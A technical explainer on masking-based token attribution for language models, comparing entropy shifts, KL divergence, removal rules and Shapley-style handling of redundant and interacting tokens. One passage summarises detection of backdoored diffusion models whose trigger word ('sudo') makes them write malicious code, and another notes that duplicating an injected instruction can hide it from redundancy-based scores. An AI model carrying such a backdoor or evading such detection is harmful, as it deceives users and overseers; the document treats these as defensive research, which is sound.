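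Without further conditions, KL is not the only decomposition of mutual information that is never negative, although Bezzi says it is and credits the proof to DeWeese and Meister. For example, if every value of the token gets a score equal to the mutual information, the scores have the right average and are never negative. *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models* (Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues, 2025) constructs a more useful alternative for continuous stimuli that is non-negative and additive over responses.

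These alternatives use more than the two distributions p and q. For a measure calculated from p and q alone, as in a masking experiment, the claim is correct:

1. Take any such measure that always averages to the mutual information. Its difference from KL must average to zero whenever the predictions p_x average to q.
2. The difference must therefore have the form Σ (p(v) − q(v)) c(v), where the numbers c(v) may depend on q but not on p.
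3. When p is very close to q, this term is proportional to the change, while KL is proportional to its square. The term is then larger than KL, and a change in the opposite direction reverses its sign, so some scores are negative.
4. The only way to avoid negative scores is for the term to be zero, which leaves KL.

The entropy shift is the version with c(v) = log₂ q(v), as in the identity above. Any formula that uses only p and q, has the right average and is never negative must be KL. If scores are additive over input tokens, some tokens will score below zero.

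### KL divergence in a study of sentence reading

*Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* studies how much readers must keep in mind partway through a sentence. Its masking design is very close to the one for entropy shifts, but it uses KL divergence instead of entropy. At each position, the researchers masked all the words from there to the end and had BERT predict them. They then masked one earlier word as well and calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at every future position. They added up the results for all the earlier words to get the storage cost at that position.

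The researchers derived KL from the log-probability drop. If the rest of the sentence were known, one could measure how much more probable an earlier word made it. A reader doesn't know the rest yet, so the researchers averaged this measure over all possible continuations, weighted by their probability given the words so far. That average is KL(p‖q). It is never negative, so the values for different words can't cancel when added, whereas entropy changes can.

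The researchers tested the measure on 30 pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. One pair was "The actor who the doctor who the reporter watched visited called the dancer" and the much easier "The reporter watched the doctor who visited the actor who called the dancer". The measure's total averaged 303 bits for the harder versions and 251 for the easier ones. The measure also improved predictions of reading times in all five sets of measurements, taken from two collections of English texts, but in one set higher values went with shorter times rather than longer ones.

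These results suggest that masking with KL partly captures how words constrain what follows. They don't show that KL is better than entropy, because the researchers didn't compare the two. Reading times are evidence more about people than about what BERT used. The calculation also treats BERT's predictions at different masked positions as independent, an assumption the researchers call "strong and unrealistic".

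### Different wordings of the same answer

People usually want to know how uncertain a model's answer is, but the entropy of its next-token prediction also depends on how the answer might be worded. Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer Paris every time and still split its probability for the first token among "Paris", "The" and "It", which raises the entropy. If the prompt includes "Reply in one word", hiding that instruction could raise the entropy considerably without making the model any less likely to answer Paris.

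Shannon's rule for successive choices separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If each wording belongs to exactly one meaning, then

H(wording) = H(meaning) + Σ P(m) H(wording given m)

where the sum runs over the meanings m. Suppose a model can express "yes" with four equally likely tokens and "no" with only one. Hiding an input token changes the probability of "yes" from 90% to 10%. The entropy over the two meanings is 0.47 bits both times. Over the five tokens, it falls from 2.27 to 0.67 bits, for an entropy shift of −1.60, simply because there are fewer ways to say no. KL is 2.54 bits in either case, as long as the four ways of saying yes keep equal shares.

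Kostal and D'Onofrio found a more extreme case of this problem in a model of a nerve fibre in a cat's ear. They described the fibre's response first by its firing rate and then by one divided by that rate, which contains the same information. Switching to the second description made the least informative sound roughly the most informative by entropy reduction, but left the KL scores unchanged. They proved that, among measures of a certain general form, only KL is unaffected by such changes of scale. Their theorem applies to continuous quantities. In a vocabulary of tokens, renaming the tokens doesn't change entropy, but splitting one answer among several tokens does, so entropy shifts depend partly on how the vocabulary divides up the possible answers.

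Semantic entropy is meant to correct for this. A researcher samples several complete answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates the entropy over the groups. Another language model usually judges whether two answers imply each other, and so belong in the same group. Lee and colleagues used this kind of entropy in their test of the ambiguous word "bank".

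To use semantic entropy with masking, a researcher would have to repeat the sampling and grouping for every hidden token. With only a few samples, chance differences between runs could be larger than the effect of hiding a minor word. Mistakes in grouping also change the score. Semantic entropy doesn't solve the problem in the shop example either, because "yes" and "no" have different meanings, and swapping their probabilities leaves the entropy over meanings unchanged.

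### Changing confidence without changing the answer

The entropy of a model's predictions can also change while its top prediction stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA2 7B. These neurons are in a model's last layer and have large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits.

The model computes its logits from a final vector. Some directions in this vector have almost no effect on the logits, and entropy neurons write mainly to these directions, which makes the vector longer. The model rescales the vector to a standard size before computing the logits, so the components that do affect the logits shrink. The logits move closer together, which raises entropy but leaves the ranking of the tokens almost unchanged.

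Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model became much more certain during the copy. One entropy neuron also became more active, which reduced this certainty. When the researchers limited the neuron to its average activity from the original passage, entropy during the copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but preventing very large errors when the model is confidently wrong.

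So a large entropy shift from masking a token doesn't always come from losing evidence about the answer. Masking the token might instead change how confident the model is. Suppose that masking a token in the France prompt halves all the logits. The probability of Paris falls from 0.90 to 0.64 and entropy rises by 0.89 bits, but the ranking of the four cities stays the same.

KL and the log-probability drop have the same problem. In the same example, KL is 0.26 bits and the drop for Paris is 0.50. Recording the top few answers in each run helps. If their order stays the same and the gaps between their logits all shrink by the same proportion, the token changed the model's confidence but not how it ranks those answers. Determining whether entropy neurons caused the change would require an experiment on the neurons themselves, because the output alone can't show it.

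### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on the question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which tokens made the model more or less certain? | Entropy shift, with its sign |
| Which tokens changed the prediction in any way? | KL divergence |
| Which tokens supported this particular answer? | Log-probability drop of that answer |
| Which tokens favoured this answer over another? | Difference between the two answers' log-probability drops |
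| How sure is the model of its meaning, whatever the wording? | Change in semantic entropy |

KL divergence is better than the absolute entropy shift for ranking the tokens a model relied on, because a token that reverses the answer can't have a KL divergence of zero. Entropy is better for finding the source of the model's uncertainty, and the log-probability drop is the easiest to interpret when there is a clear answer to explain.

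Anyone with access to the full distributions can calculate KL divergence alongside the entropy shift without extra runs, and the two scores together are more informative than either alone. A high KL with an entropy shift near zero suggests that the token changed what the model predicted but not how sure it was. In the shop example, "not" would show this pattern.

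## Ways of hiding a token, and the damage each does

Both the entropy shift and KL divergence depend on what the model receives in place of the hidden token. Masking experiments assume that any change in them comes from losing the token's information, not from the strangeness of the altered input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) calls this concern "rarely addressed" and notes that strange inputs can make an otherwise sound method unfaithful.

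### The removal rules

| Removal rule | What the model receives | Token positions | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask symbol | A special symbol in place of the token | Unchanged | Models trained to fill in masked text |
| Deletion | The text without the token | Later tokens move up one place | Any model |
| Padding or unknown-word symbol | A filler symbol in place of the token | Unchanged | Any model with such a symbol, though few have seen it mid-sentence |
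| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the token's vector | Unchanged | Models whose input vectors the researcher can edit |
| Blocked attention | The full text, with one token that no other position can read | Unchanged | Transformers whose attention the researcher can edit |
| Sampled replacement | The text with another token in that place | Unchanged if the replacement is also one token | Any model |
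| Averaging over replacements | Many versions of the text, one per replacement | Unchanged if each replacement is one token | Any model that returns probabilities |

Deletion is the simplest way to hide a token, but it often leaves a fluent text with a different meaning. Deleting "not" from "The shop is not open today" produces a clear statement that the shop is open, so the model receives false evidence rather than just less evidence.

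In this literature, "zero" can mean token number zero in the vocabulary, which for BERT is the padding symbol that software adds to make short texts a common length. It can also mean a vector of zeros. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) points out that using this vector assumes "the zero vector bears no information". Nothing in training guarantees this, because the zero vector is a point in space like any other. The paper uses a learned replacement vector instead.

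Blocked attention sets every other position's attention weight on the hidden token to zero. Researchers have to do this in all layers, because by the last layer other positions will already have copied the token's information. The remaining weights must still add up to one, so the weights on the other tokens increase.

### How strange inputs distort entropy

An unfamiliar symbol can raise entropy by itself. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a film-review classifier that was 97.9% sure that "It's also, clearly, great fun" was positive. Its confidence fell to 89.0% when they replaced the second comma with the padding symbol. With two labels, entropy rises from 0.15 to 0.50 bits, so the comma gets an entropy shift of 0.35 bits, though it conveys no information about the film.

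Deleting words can also make a model more confident. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One reading-comprehension model received a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. Questions in that dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average. People scored 32 out of 100 with the shortened questions and 81 with the originals.

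For another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the passage named the practice grounds of two teams. Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence in where the answer began rose from 90% to 92%. Feng and colleagues argue that the low score for "Broncos" reflects a failure of the model rather than the method, because the model made little use of the word.

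That may be right, but the deletion doesn't prove it. The model might use the team name when it is present and guess confidently when it isn't. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", the other team, would help distinguish these explanations. If the answer changed to the Panthers' practice ground, the model was using the name.

In the previous section's error term, H(r) − H(q), q is the correct average prediction and r is the prediction the removal rule produces. The padding symbol makes this term positive, and overconfidence on meaningless text makes it negative. Feng and colleagues tried to reduce the overconfidence by training their models to have high entropy on the shortened inputs. After this training, the average shortened question grew to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

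### Why unfamiliarity matters

When a researcher hides a token and changes nothing else, the token's absence causes any change in that particular model's prediction, so one could argue that the score needs no correction. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the causal claim but object that people expect a relevance score to reflect what a model learned from its data. Training gives a model no guidance on inputs unlike any it has seen, so its predictions on them depend heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights.

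One example is a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, which the classifier never saw during sentiment training, so every word's score is measured against the same arbitrary prediction.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the loss of information from "spoofing", in which the replacement adds information. The model may process the altered input as a different normal input, as when "not" disappears from the sentence about the shop, or it may receive a combination absent from its training data, as with the padding symbol in the film review. A good removal rule limits both kinds of spoofing.

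### Comparing the damage

Hase and colleagues compared five rules for hiding tokens, using classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on each of two tasks, judging film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. They hid the same tokens under every rule, so the differences in lost accuracy came from the rules.

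Blocking attention to a token or replacing it with the mask symbol did the least damage. With BERT on film reviews, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol. With RoBERTa on the same task, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention. Kim and colleagues had left the mask symbol out of their experiments because they thought it would obviously be unfamiliar to a classifier trained without it. The later results suggest that BERT's pretraining with the symbol still helped.

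Averaging over replacements, the rule that information theory recommends, did worst, often by more than 10 points. This probably has more to do with how much text was missing than with the rule itself. If 80% of a review is gone, the replacement model has to write most of it, and it may produce a fluent review with a different opinion, which gets a different label. Accuracy would then fall even if none of the inputs looked strange. When only one token is missing, the context usually limits the possible replacements far more.

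Most chat models have no mask symbol, so researchers can't use the best rule in this comparison on them. The closest substitute is blocked attention, for researchers who can edit the model's attention, but Hase and colleagues tested it on classifiers rather than on models that write text. They found that training a classifier on partly hidden text almost removed the differences between the rules.

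### Averaging over replacements

Input marginalization, the method of Kim and colleagues, calculates the ideal average from the previous section, q = Σ w(x) p_x, almost directly:

1. Put a mask symbol in the token's place and have BERT estimate w(x), the probability that the missing token was x, for every candidate x.
2. Insert each candidate in turn and run the model that needs explaining to get its prediction, p_x.
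3. Average the predictions, weighting each by w(x).
4. Compare the average with the prediction for the full input.

The candidates for the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" included "a", with a probability of 0.9%, and "not", with 0.2%. Inserting "a" left the review at 97.7% positive, while "not" lowered it to 45.7%. But "not" is so unlikely there that it moves the average by only about 0.1 percentage points.

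Kim and colleagues compared log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a label's probability and the probability of everything else. Entropy can replace log-odds in the last step, but only if it is calculated after averaging the predictions. In the earlier shop example, the entropy is the same whether the missing word was "not" or "still", so averaging the entropies gives a shift of zero instead of the correct 0.21 bits. Across all the values a token could take, shifts calculated from averaged entropies always average to zero, however much the token matters.

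Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with the padding symbol. The lower score is better evidence that input marginalization's explanations are plausible than that they are faithful, since a classifier might rely on a word that people consider neutral. But the difference fits the comma example, where most of the effect of replacing the comma with the padding symbol seemed to come from the symbol itself.

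The scores also depend on the model that supplies the replacements. In one comparison of positive reviews, "movie" scored 0.631 and "film" 0.256 with the standard version of BERT. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.321 and 0.007 with the same classifier. A replacement model trained on film reviews gives more weight to words such as "film", so the average stays closer to the original prediction.

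BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, but most are very unlikely in any given place. Ignoring candidates with a probability of one in 100,000 or less left 791 on average, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.9999 with the full calculation. Averaging over the remaining candidates still takes far more computation than using a mask symbol.

### Replacement probabilities from the same model

An autoregressive model reads only from left to right, so it can't directly predict a missing token from the text on both sides. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, get around this with Bayes' rule. The replacement probability is

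w(x) = P(x | before) × P(after | before, x) / Σ P(z | before) × P(after | before, z)

Here "before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the gap, and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. An autoregressive model can compute both factors. The first is its next-token prediction at the gap. The second is the probability it gives to the rest of the prompt once x is in place, which is the product of the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

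The table below uses invented numbers for the gap in "The shop is (blank) open today". It ignores all other candidates.

| Candidate | Probability after "The shop is" | Probability that "open today" follows | Product | w(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 10% |
| "still" | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 90% |
| "closed" | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

"Closed" is the most likely next word, but the rest of the sentence rules it out. This method keeps the token's position and leaves only its value unspecified. It needs no second model, so the scores don't depend on how accurate BERT is on the subject.

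Shilpika and colleagues use these weights to calculate the probability of a whole response when one prompt token is unknown. Their score is

A = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token unknown)]

This is a log-probability drop for the response, not an entropy shift. A negative score means the response would be more probable if the token were unknown. Shilpika and colleagues also calculate entropies, but these describe w(x), the range of tokens that could have filled the gap in the prompt. For "The capital of France is", their entropy at "France" measures how uncertain the model would be about the country, whereas an entropy shift measures how uncertain it becomes about the capital. Averaging the next-token predictions with the same weights could produce an entropy shift, but they didn't try this.

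Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, on seven prompts adapted from standard benchmarks. Most tokens with scores near zero also had low entropy, so the rest of the prompt already implied them. But in the older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many tokens with scores near zero could have been replaced by a wide range of others. The researchers call these "noise tokens" and take a large number of them as a sign of incomplete training. Seven prompts are weak evidence for this, and some words should behave this way. For example, a character's name that appears only once in a story could be almost anything without affecting how the story continues.

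One prompt contained a text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", followed by a question about the probe's launch date. Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters, gave the right year but then began to describe the grammar of the sentence. The second half of "Passage", "age", had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence", as in "Sentence". The researchers therefore changed the label to "Sentence", and the response became more coherent, though this is a single case.

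Averaging doesn't solve the problem of the last input token, because the average then mixes predictions for several different kinds of continuation.

### Sampling a few replacements

A researcher can sample replacements instead of trying them all. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces a random 30% of the tokens with ones predicted by RoBERTa and measures how far the probability of the target token falls. If it falls, the replaced tokens gain relevance and the others lose it. The procedure repeats with new random choices until the target stays among the model's three most likely predictions even when the 70% of tokens ranked least relevant are replaced.

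Zhao and Shan tested this on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They also tried replacing tokens with random ones and with random ones of the same part of speech. RoBERTa's replacements met the stopping rule after 108 to 364 steps on average, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 for random tokens. But plausible replacements were not clearly more faithful. On one of the study's two measures of faithfulness, random tokens did better than RoBERTa's in all six models.

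Sampling replacements is riskier when measuring entropy than when tracking the probability of one token, as ReAGent does. A single replacement may leave the model just as certain of a different prediction, as when "Italy" replaces "France". Averaging over a few samples reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the entropy of that average tends to be lower than the entropy of the full average. Researchers who can run only a few samples should therefore keep the predictions, average them, and check whether the entropy is still rising as they add more.

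### Replacing a token with a trained constant

Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces every value with the same vector. They train this vector to keep the altered model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over many inputs. Because the vector is the same for every input, it can't contain information about any particular one.

This should work because only the second term in the previous section's formula for the mean KL score, KL(q‖r), depends on the removal rule. The vector with the lowest mean KL therefore brings r closest to the ideal average q.

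Most of Li and Janson's experiments concern a model's internal parts. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced one part at a time with zeros, its average value, or the trained constant, and measured how much worse the predictions became on sentences where the model had to work out who received something. For the median part, the trained constant did 11% as much damage as zeros and 33% as much as the average. None of these replacements retains any information about the input, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. On this task, spoofing accounted for most of the apparent importance of a part set to zero.

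They also applied the method to input tokens. In prompts such as one asking for the city of the Eiffel Tower, they replaced the vectors of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL with trained constants. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% with the full prompt to 8.7%. Adding random noise to the vectors, an older technique, lowered it only to 12.3%. Noise can leave part of the original information in place, so it is a poor way to hide a token completely.

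A trained constant requires only one run per hidden token once training is done. Training requires access to the model's gradients and a set of similar prompts, so the method is better suited to studying one kind of question in depth than to explaining arbitrary prompts.

### Diffusion models that expect hidden tokens

Masked diffusion language models start with an answer of only mask symbols and fill it in over several steps. In pre-training, they learn to restore tokens hidden anywhere in a text. They are therefore already trained with a mask symbol that means what a masking experiment needs it to mean, that a token is present but its value is unknown.

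Diffusion models also have a mathematical advantage. In training, a model scores best on average by predicting the correct probabilities given only the visible tokens. Those probabilities are the average q over everything the hidden token could have been, so a well-trained model can approximate that average in one run, without trying any replacements. BERT has some of this advantage, but diffusion models learn from texts with many more gaps.

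The advantage may be smaller in chat models. Their later training typically hides only parts of the answer, so gaps in the prompt are less common than in pre-training.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses masking to find hidden triggers. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a particular word, such as "sudo", appears in the prompt, and then to write malicious code. Wang and colleagues put 128 mask symbols after the prompt and have the model predict them all in one step. They then mask each prompt token in turn and use KL divergence to measure how much the prediction at each answer position changes. A token's influence is the average KL divergence over the five positions that changed most, because a trigger may affect only a small part of the answer.

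Ordinary words also affect answers, so influence alone isn't enough to identify a trigger. In one setting, influence separated prompts with triggers from those without no better than chance. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply influence by a second score, which is high when the rest of the prompt doesn't make the token more likely. Across 40 backdoored models, the combined score detected 99.3% of the prompts with triggers, with false alarms on 5% of the others. The best existing method they adapted detected 54.8%. The highest-scoring token was the trigger more than 99% of the time.

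This is unusually direct evidence that masking can find a token that controls a model's output, because the researchers knew which token it was. But triggers are designed to dominate the answer, so they are easier to find than the ordinary words most explanations are about. Entropy might also work, since Wang and colleagues say that a trigger concentrates the predictions and that this effect weakens without it. They measured only KL divergence, so this remains untested.

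### Checking for damage from the removal rule

The simplest way to check whether a token's score depends on how it was hidden is to repeat the experiment with another masking rule. If the token ranks high with deletion, blocked attention and a plausible replacement, its score is unlikely to be an artifact of any one of them. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared blocked attention with random replacements when testing explanation methods. The choice made little difference with Mistral 7B, while random tokens made explanations look slightly less faithful with GPT-2 but didn't change the ranking of the methods. This is some evidence that comparisons between methods hold up under either rule, though the scores of individual tokens could still have changed.

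*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, blocked attention and the mask symbol. Averaging reduces the influence of any one method, but it also hides disagreements between them. It is more informative to report the scores separately and treat a token as doubtful if its score changes sign or its rank changes greatly between methods.

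A second check is to measure the effect of the removal rule itself. A researcher can add a few filler words that shouldn't affect the answer, hide each of them with the same rule and subtract their average shift from every score:

corrected sᵢ = sᵢ − average shift of the filler words

Suppose the mask symbol adds 0.4 bits of entropy wherever it appears. A token with a true shift of −0.5 bits then scores −0.1, while an irrelevant token scores 0.4 and ranks higher by absolute value. Subtracting 0.4 from every score restores the right order, but it doesn't change a ranking by signed score. The correction assumes that the symbol adds the same amount of entropy everywhere, so the spread of the filler scores matters as much as their average. If they range from 0 to 0.8 bits, a difference of 0.3 bits between two real tokens could come from the mask symbol alone.

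Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, offer a more elaborate correction. They measure bias by comparing how often a model gives each answer on normal inputs and on inputs with random parts hidden. If one answer becomes much more common when parts are hidden, the removal rule is probably biasing the model towards it. Without changing the model itself, they then fit a simple linear adjustment to its logits so that its predictions for the altered inputs better match its answers to the originals.

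They tested this on medical images, tables and exam questions. For the exam questions, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The bias depended strongly on how much of the input was missing, and adjusting separately for different amounts worked better than using a single adjustment. Leave-one-out should therefore be less biased than methods that hide many tokens at once, at least with long prompts.

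The full adjustment needs a number for every pair of possible answers, which is easy for a multiple-choice question but takes 40 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Researchers could restrict the prediction to a short list of answers, or use the simpler version that Sridhar and colleagues suggest, which rescales and shifts each logit separately.

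## Redundant and interacting tokens

Leave-one-out would be unreliable even with a perfect removal rule, because the remaining tokens may repeat the hidden token's information or be useless without it. The very small examples below show both problems. They assume an ideal model, which correctly averages its predictions over everything the hidden token could have been.

### Two one-bit examples

In the prompt "The coin landed heads. Yes, heads. Which side is up?", either occurrence of "heads" is enough to answer the question. If a researcher hides both, the two sides are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit.

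Answering the prompt "Ann's coin landed heads and Ben's landed tails. Do the coins match?" requires both results. A model given only Ann's result can do no better than even odds.

| What the model can see | Entropy, repeated answer | Entropy, matching coins |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Only one of them | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Neither | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the repeated-answer example, each "heads" has a leave-one-out score of zero, although hiding both raises the entropy by 1 bit. In the matching-coins example, "heads" and "tails" score 1 bit each, for a total of 2 bits, although hiding both raises the entropy by only 1 bit.

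Information theorists call these two situations redundancy and synergy. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) illustrates both with nerve cells. Checking whether two coins differ is the logical operation "exclusive or", which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls the canonical example of synergy.

Changing the measure doesn't help with redundancy. Hiding one "heads" doesn't change the predicted distribution at all, so KL divergence and the log-probability drop are also zero. Hiding everything except one token reverses the errors, giving each "heads" a score of 1 bit and each of the two words about the matching coins a score of zero.

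Synergy also explains the large scores in the France prompt, where "France" had an entropy shift of 1.38 bits and "capital" 1.23. Suppose that hiding both words leaves the four cities equally likely, with an entropy of 2 bits. The joint shift is then 1.38 bits, about half the sum of the separate scores, because neither word reduces the entropy much without the other.

Exact repetition is easy to handle by masking all copies of a name or phrase together and giving them one score. Paraphrases are harder, because someone first has to notice that two passages mean the same thing.

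### Should repeated information score zero?

Some researchers want redundant text to score zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of a prompt by the mutual information between that part and the prediction, given all the other parts, and then divide by the total. They argue that repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important, and that crediting every copy gives a false impression of several independent sources.

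Sengupta and colleagues give an example in which a person asks the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats this, C says to turn right, and the person turns left. The researchers want A to get most of the credit and B almost none, but they prove that exact copies both score zero under their formula, so A gets no credit either.

They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original text unchanged. The coin prompt is a counterexample. If "heads" appears once, it gets all the credit, but adding a second "heads" reduces the first one's score to zero.

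This matters for one proposed use, detecting malicious instructions that an attacker has slipped into a prompt. An attacker who wrote the instruction twice could reduce the scores of both copies to zero.

A relevance score of zero correctly indicates that removing this one passage would not change the prediction, but it is weak evidence that the model did not use the passage.

### Dividing the entropy among the tokens

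The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are tokens, and the payoff of a set of tokens is how far the entropy falls when the model can see them. Imagine revealing the tokens one at a time and recording the fall in entropy at each step. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [H(S) − H(S ∪ {i})]

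The sum runs over every set S of tokens that doesn't include i. H(S) is the entropy when the model sees only the tokens in S, and n is the number of tokens. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Two tokens have only two orders, so the calculation is short. For one of the two words in each coin prompt:

| When the word appears | Fall in entropy, repeated answer | Fall in entropy, matching coins |
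|---|---|---|
| Before the other word | 1 − 0 = 1 bit | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
| After the other word | 0 − 0 = 0 bits | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ bit | ½ bit |

Leave-one-out uses only the row in which the word comes last. The Shapley value averages both rows, and the scores now add up to the total entropy change of 1 bit. Shapley scores always add up to the total change, because the changes along each order do. In the France prompt, "France" gets 0.77 bits and "capital" gets 0.61, for a total of 1.38. Individual scores can still be negative, as with "former".

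The half-bit scores follow from two requirements, that the scores add up to the total and that tokens contributing equally to every set score the same. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets both requirements, gives zero to a token that never contributes anything, and gives each token the sum of its separate scores when several payoffs are added together.

But although the score is half a bit in both prompts, deleting one "heads" from the repeated answer has no effect, while deleting "tails" from the question about matching coins makes it unanswerable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same two-player game, with two identical AI models in place of the tokens, to prove that Shapley values can't detect redundancy. Each model gets positive credit even though the other could replace it completely.

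### Telling redundancy from synergy

One extra run per pair of tokens recovers much of the difference. If s₁ and s₂ are the leave-one-out scores and s₁₂ is the entropy shift from hiding both, the interaction is

interaction = s₁ + s₂ − s₁₂

This is −1 bit for the repeated answer and +1 bit for the matching coins. For "France" and "capital" it is +1.23 bits, so synergy outweighs redundancy.

An interaction of zero is ambiguous. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, point out that measures of this kind mix redundancy and synergy, which can cancel. Suppose an answer has two parts, each with two equally likely values, and compare these cases:

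| | Separate tokens | Mixed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First part of the answer | Only token 1 reveals it | Either token reveals it |
| Second part of the answer | Only token 2 reveals it | Only both tokens together reveal it |
| Entropy with one token hidden | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy with both hidden | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Interaction | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Shapley values | 1 bit each | 1 bit each |

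No formula that uses only these entropies can distinguish the two cases, so researchers also need a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define it as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. This comes to 1 bit in both cases, since every token gives 1 bit about every answer. That is reasonable for the mixed tokens but not for the separate tokens, which have nothing in common. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* points out that, in general, two sources can give the same amount of information without giving the same information.

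In a masking experiment, the predicted distributions can show whether two tokens are mixed or separate. Hiding either of two mixed tokens leaves the same two answers possible, while hiding token 1 of a separate pair leaves a different two answers possible than hiding token 2. This is another reason to store the distributions and not just their entropies.

Longer prompts need a more general measure, because two tokens may be redundant only when a third is visible. The pairwise Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between two tokens over many choices of which other tokens are visible. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests this index on a text classifier that identifies what a user wants. The researchers planted five invented tokens in the classifier's Portuguese training data. One token determined a label by itself, two others were interchangeable, and the last two determined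 a label only together.

On the redundant items, the index reached a macro F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.300 for a Bayesian method that the researchers also tested. However, the classifier hadn't learned all the planted rules. It showed the intended pattern for every redundant item, but for only 35% to 38% of the items with a single decisive token and 3% to 6% of the synergistic ones. The result is therefore good evidence about redundancy but almost none about synergy. It also concerns a classifier's labels rather than the entropy of a language model's predictions.

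### Entropy games and conditional independence

"The entropy when the model sees only some of the tokens" can mean several things. Watson and colleagues set out a family of games with different payoffs. These are the three that matter most here:

| Payoff of a set of features | What the Shapley values add up to |
|---|---|
| Minus the entropy of the prediction from those features alone | Entropy with no features minus entropy with all of them |
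| Minus the KL divergence of that prediction from the full one | KL divergence between the full prediction and the one with no features |
| Average entropy of the model's predictions over all values the hidden features could take | Entropy for this input minus the average entropy over all inputs |

The payoff in the top row is the one from the coin examples, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the scores.

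As with single tokens, KL is the better choice for finding what a model relied on. Unlike KL scores taken from one step to the next, KL contributions add up here because the payoff compares every set of tokens with the same full prediction. However, some contributions can be negative.

Watson and colleagues used the average-entropy payoff in all their experiments. It instead measures which features make the model more or less certain than usual. In both coin prompts, an ideal model is certain of the answer however the coins landed, so the average entropy is zero for every set of tokens and every word scores zero. The same problem arises in input marginalization when a researcher averages the entropies instead of the predictions.

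Watson and colleagues' main theoretical result concerns conditional independence. An outcome is conditionally independent of a feature, given some other features, if the feature adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. They prove that, with the entropy or KL payoff, this is true exactly when adding the feature to those others contributes zero for every possible input. For example, the second "heads" adds no information once the first is known, so its leave-one-out score is zero whichever way the coin landed.

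A zero for one particular input is weaker evidence, because positive and negative effects can cancel. In one example, X and Z are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and an event has probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. Without knowing either coin, the probability is 0.4. Learning that X is 1 raises it to 0.6. The entropy is 0.97 bits at both probabilities, so learning X contributes nothing to the entropy game. If Z is also 1, the true probability is 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6, so learning X contributes nothing to the KL game either.

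Watson and colleagues prove that exact cancellation is vanishingly rare among all possible distributions, but they warn that near-cancellation may be common in finite data. Three other limits matter for masking:

- The theorem assumes correct probabilities, which a language model with hidden tokens may not provide.
- It applies to a feature's contribution to one set, while a Shapley value averages over many sets. Watson and colleagues concede that this averaging will "muddy the waters somewhat".
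- It doesn't cover the average-entropy payoff from their experiments. The coin prompts show why it couldn't, since there the words determine the answer and still score zero.

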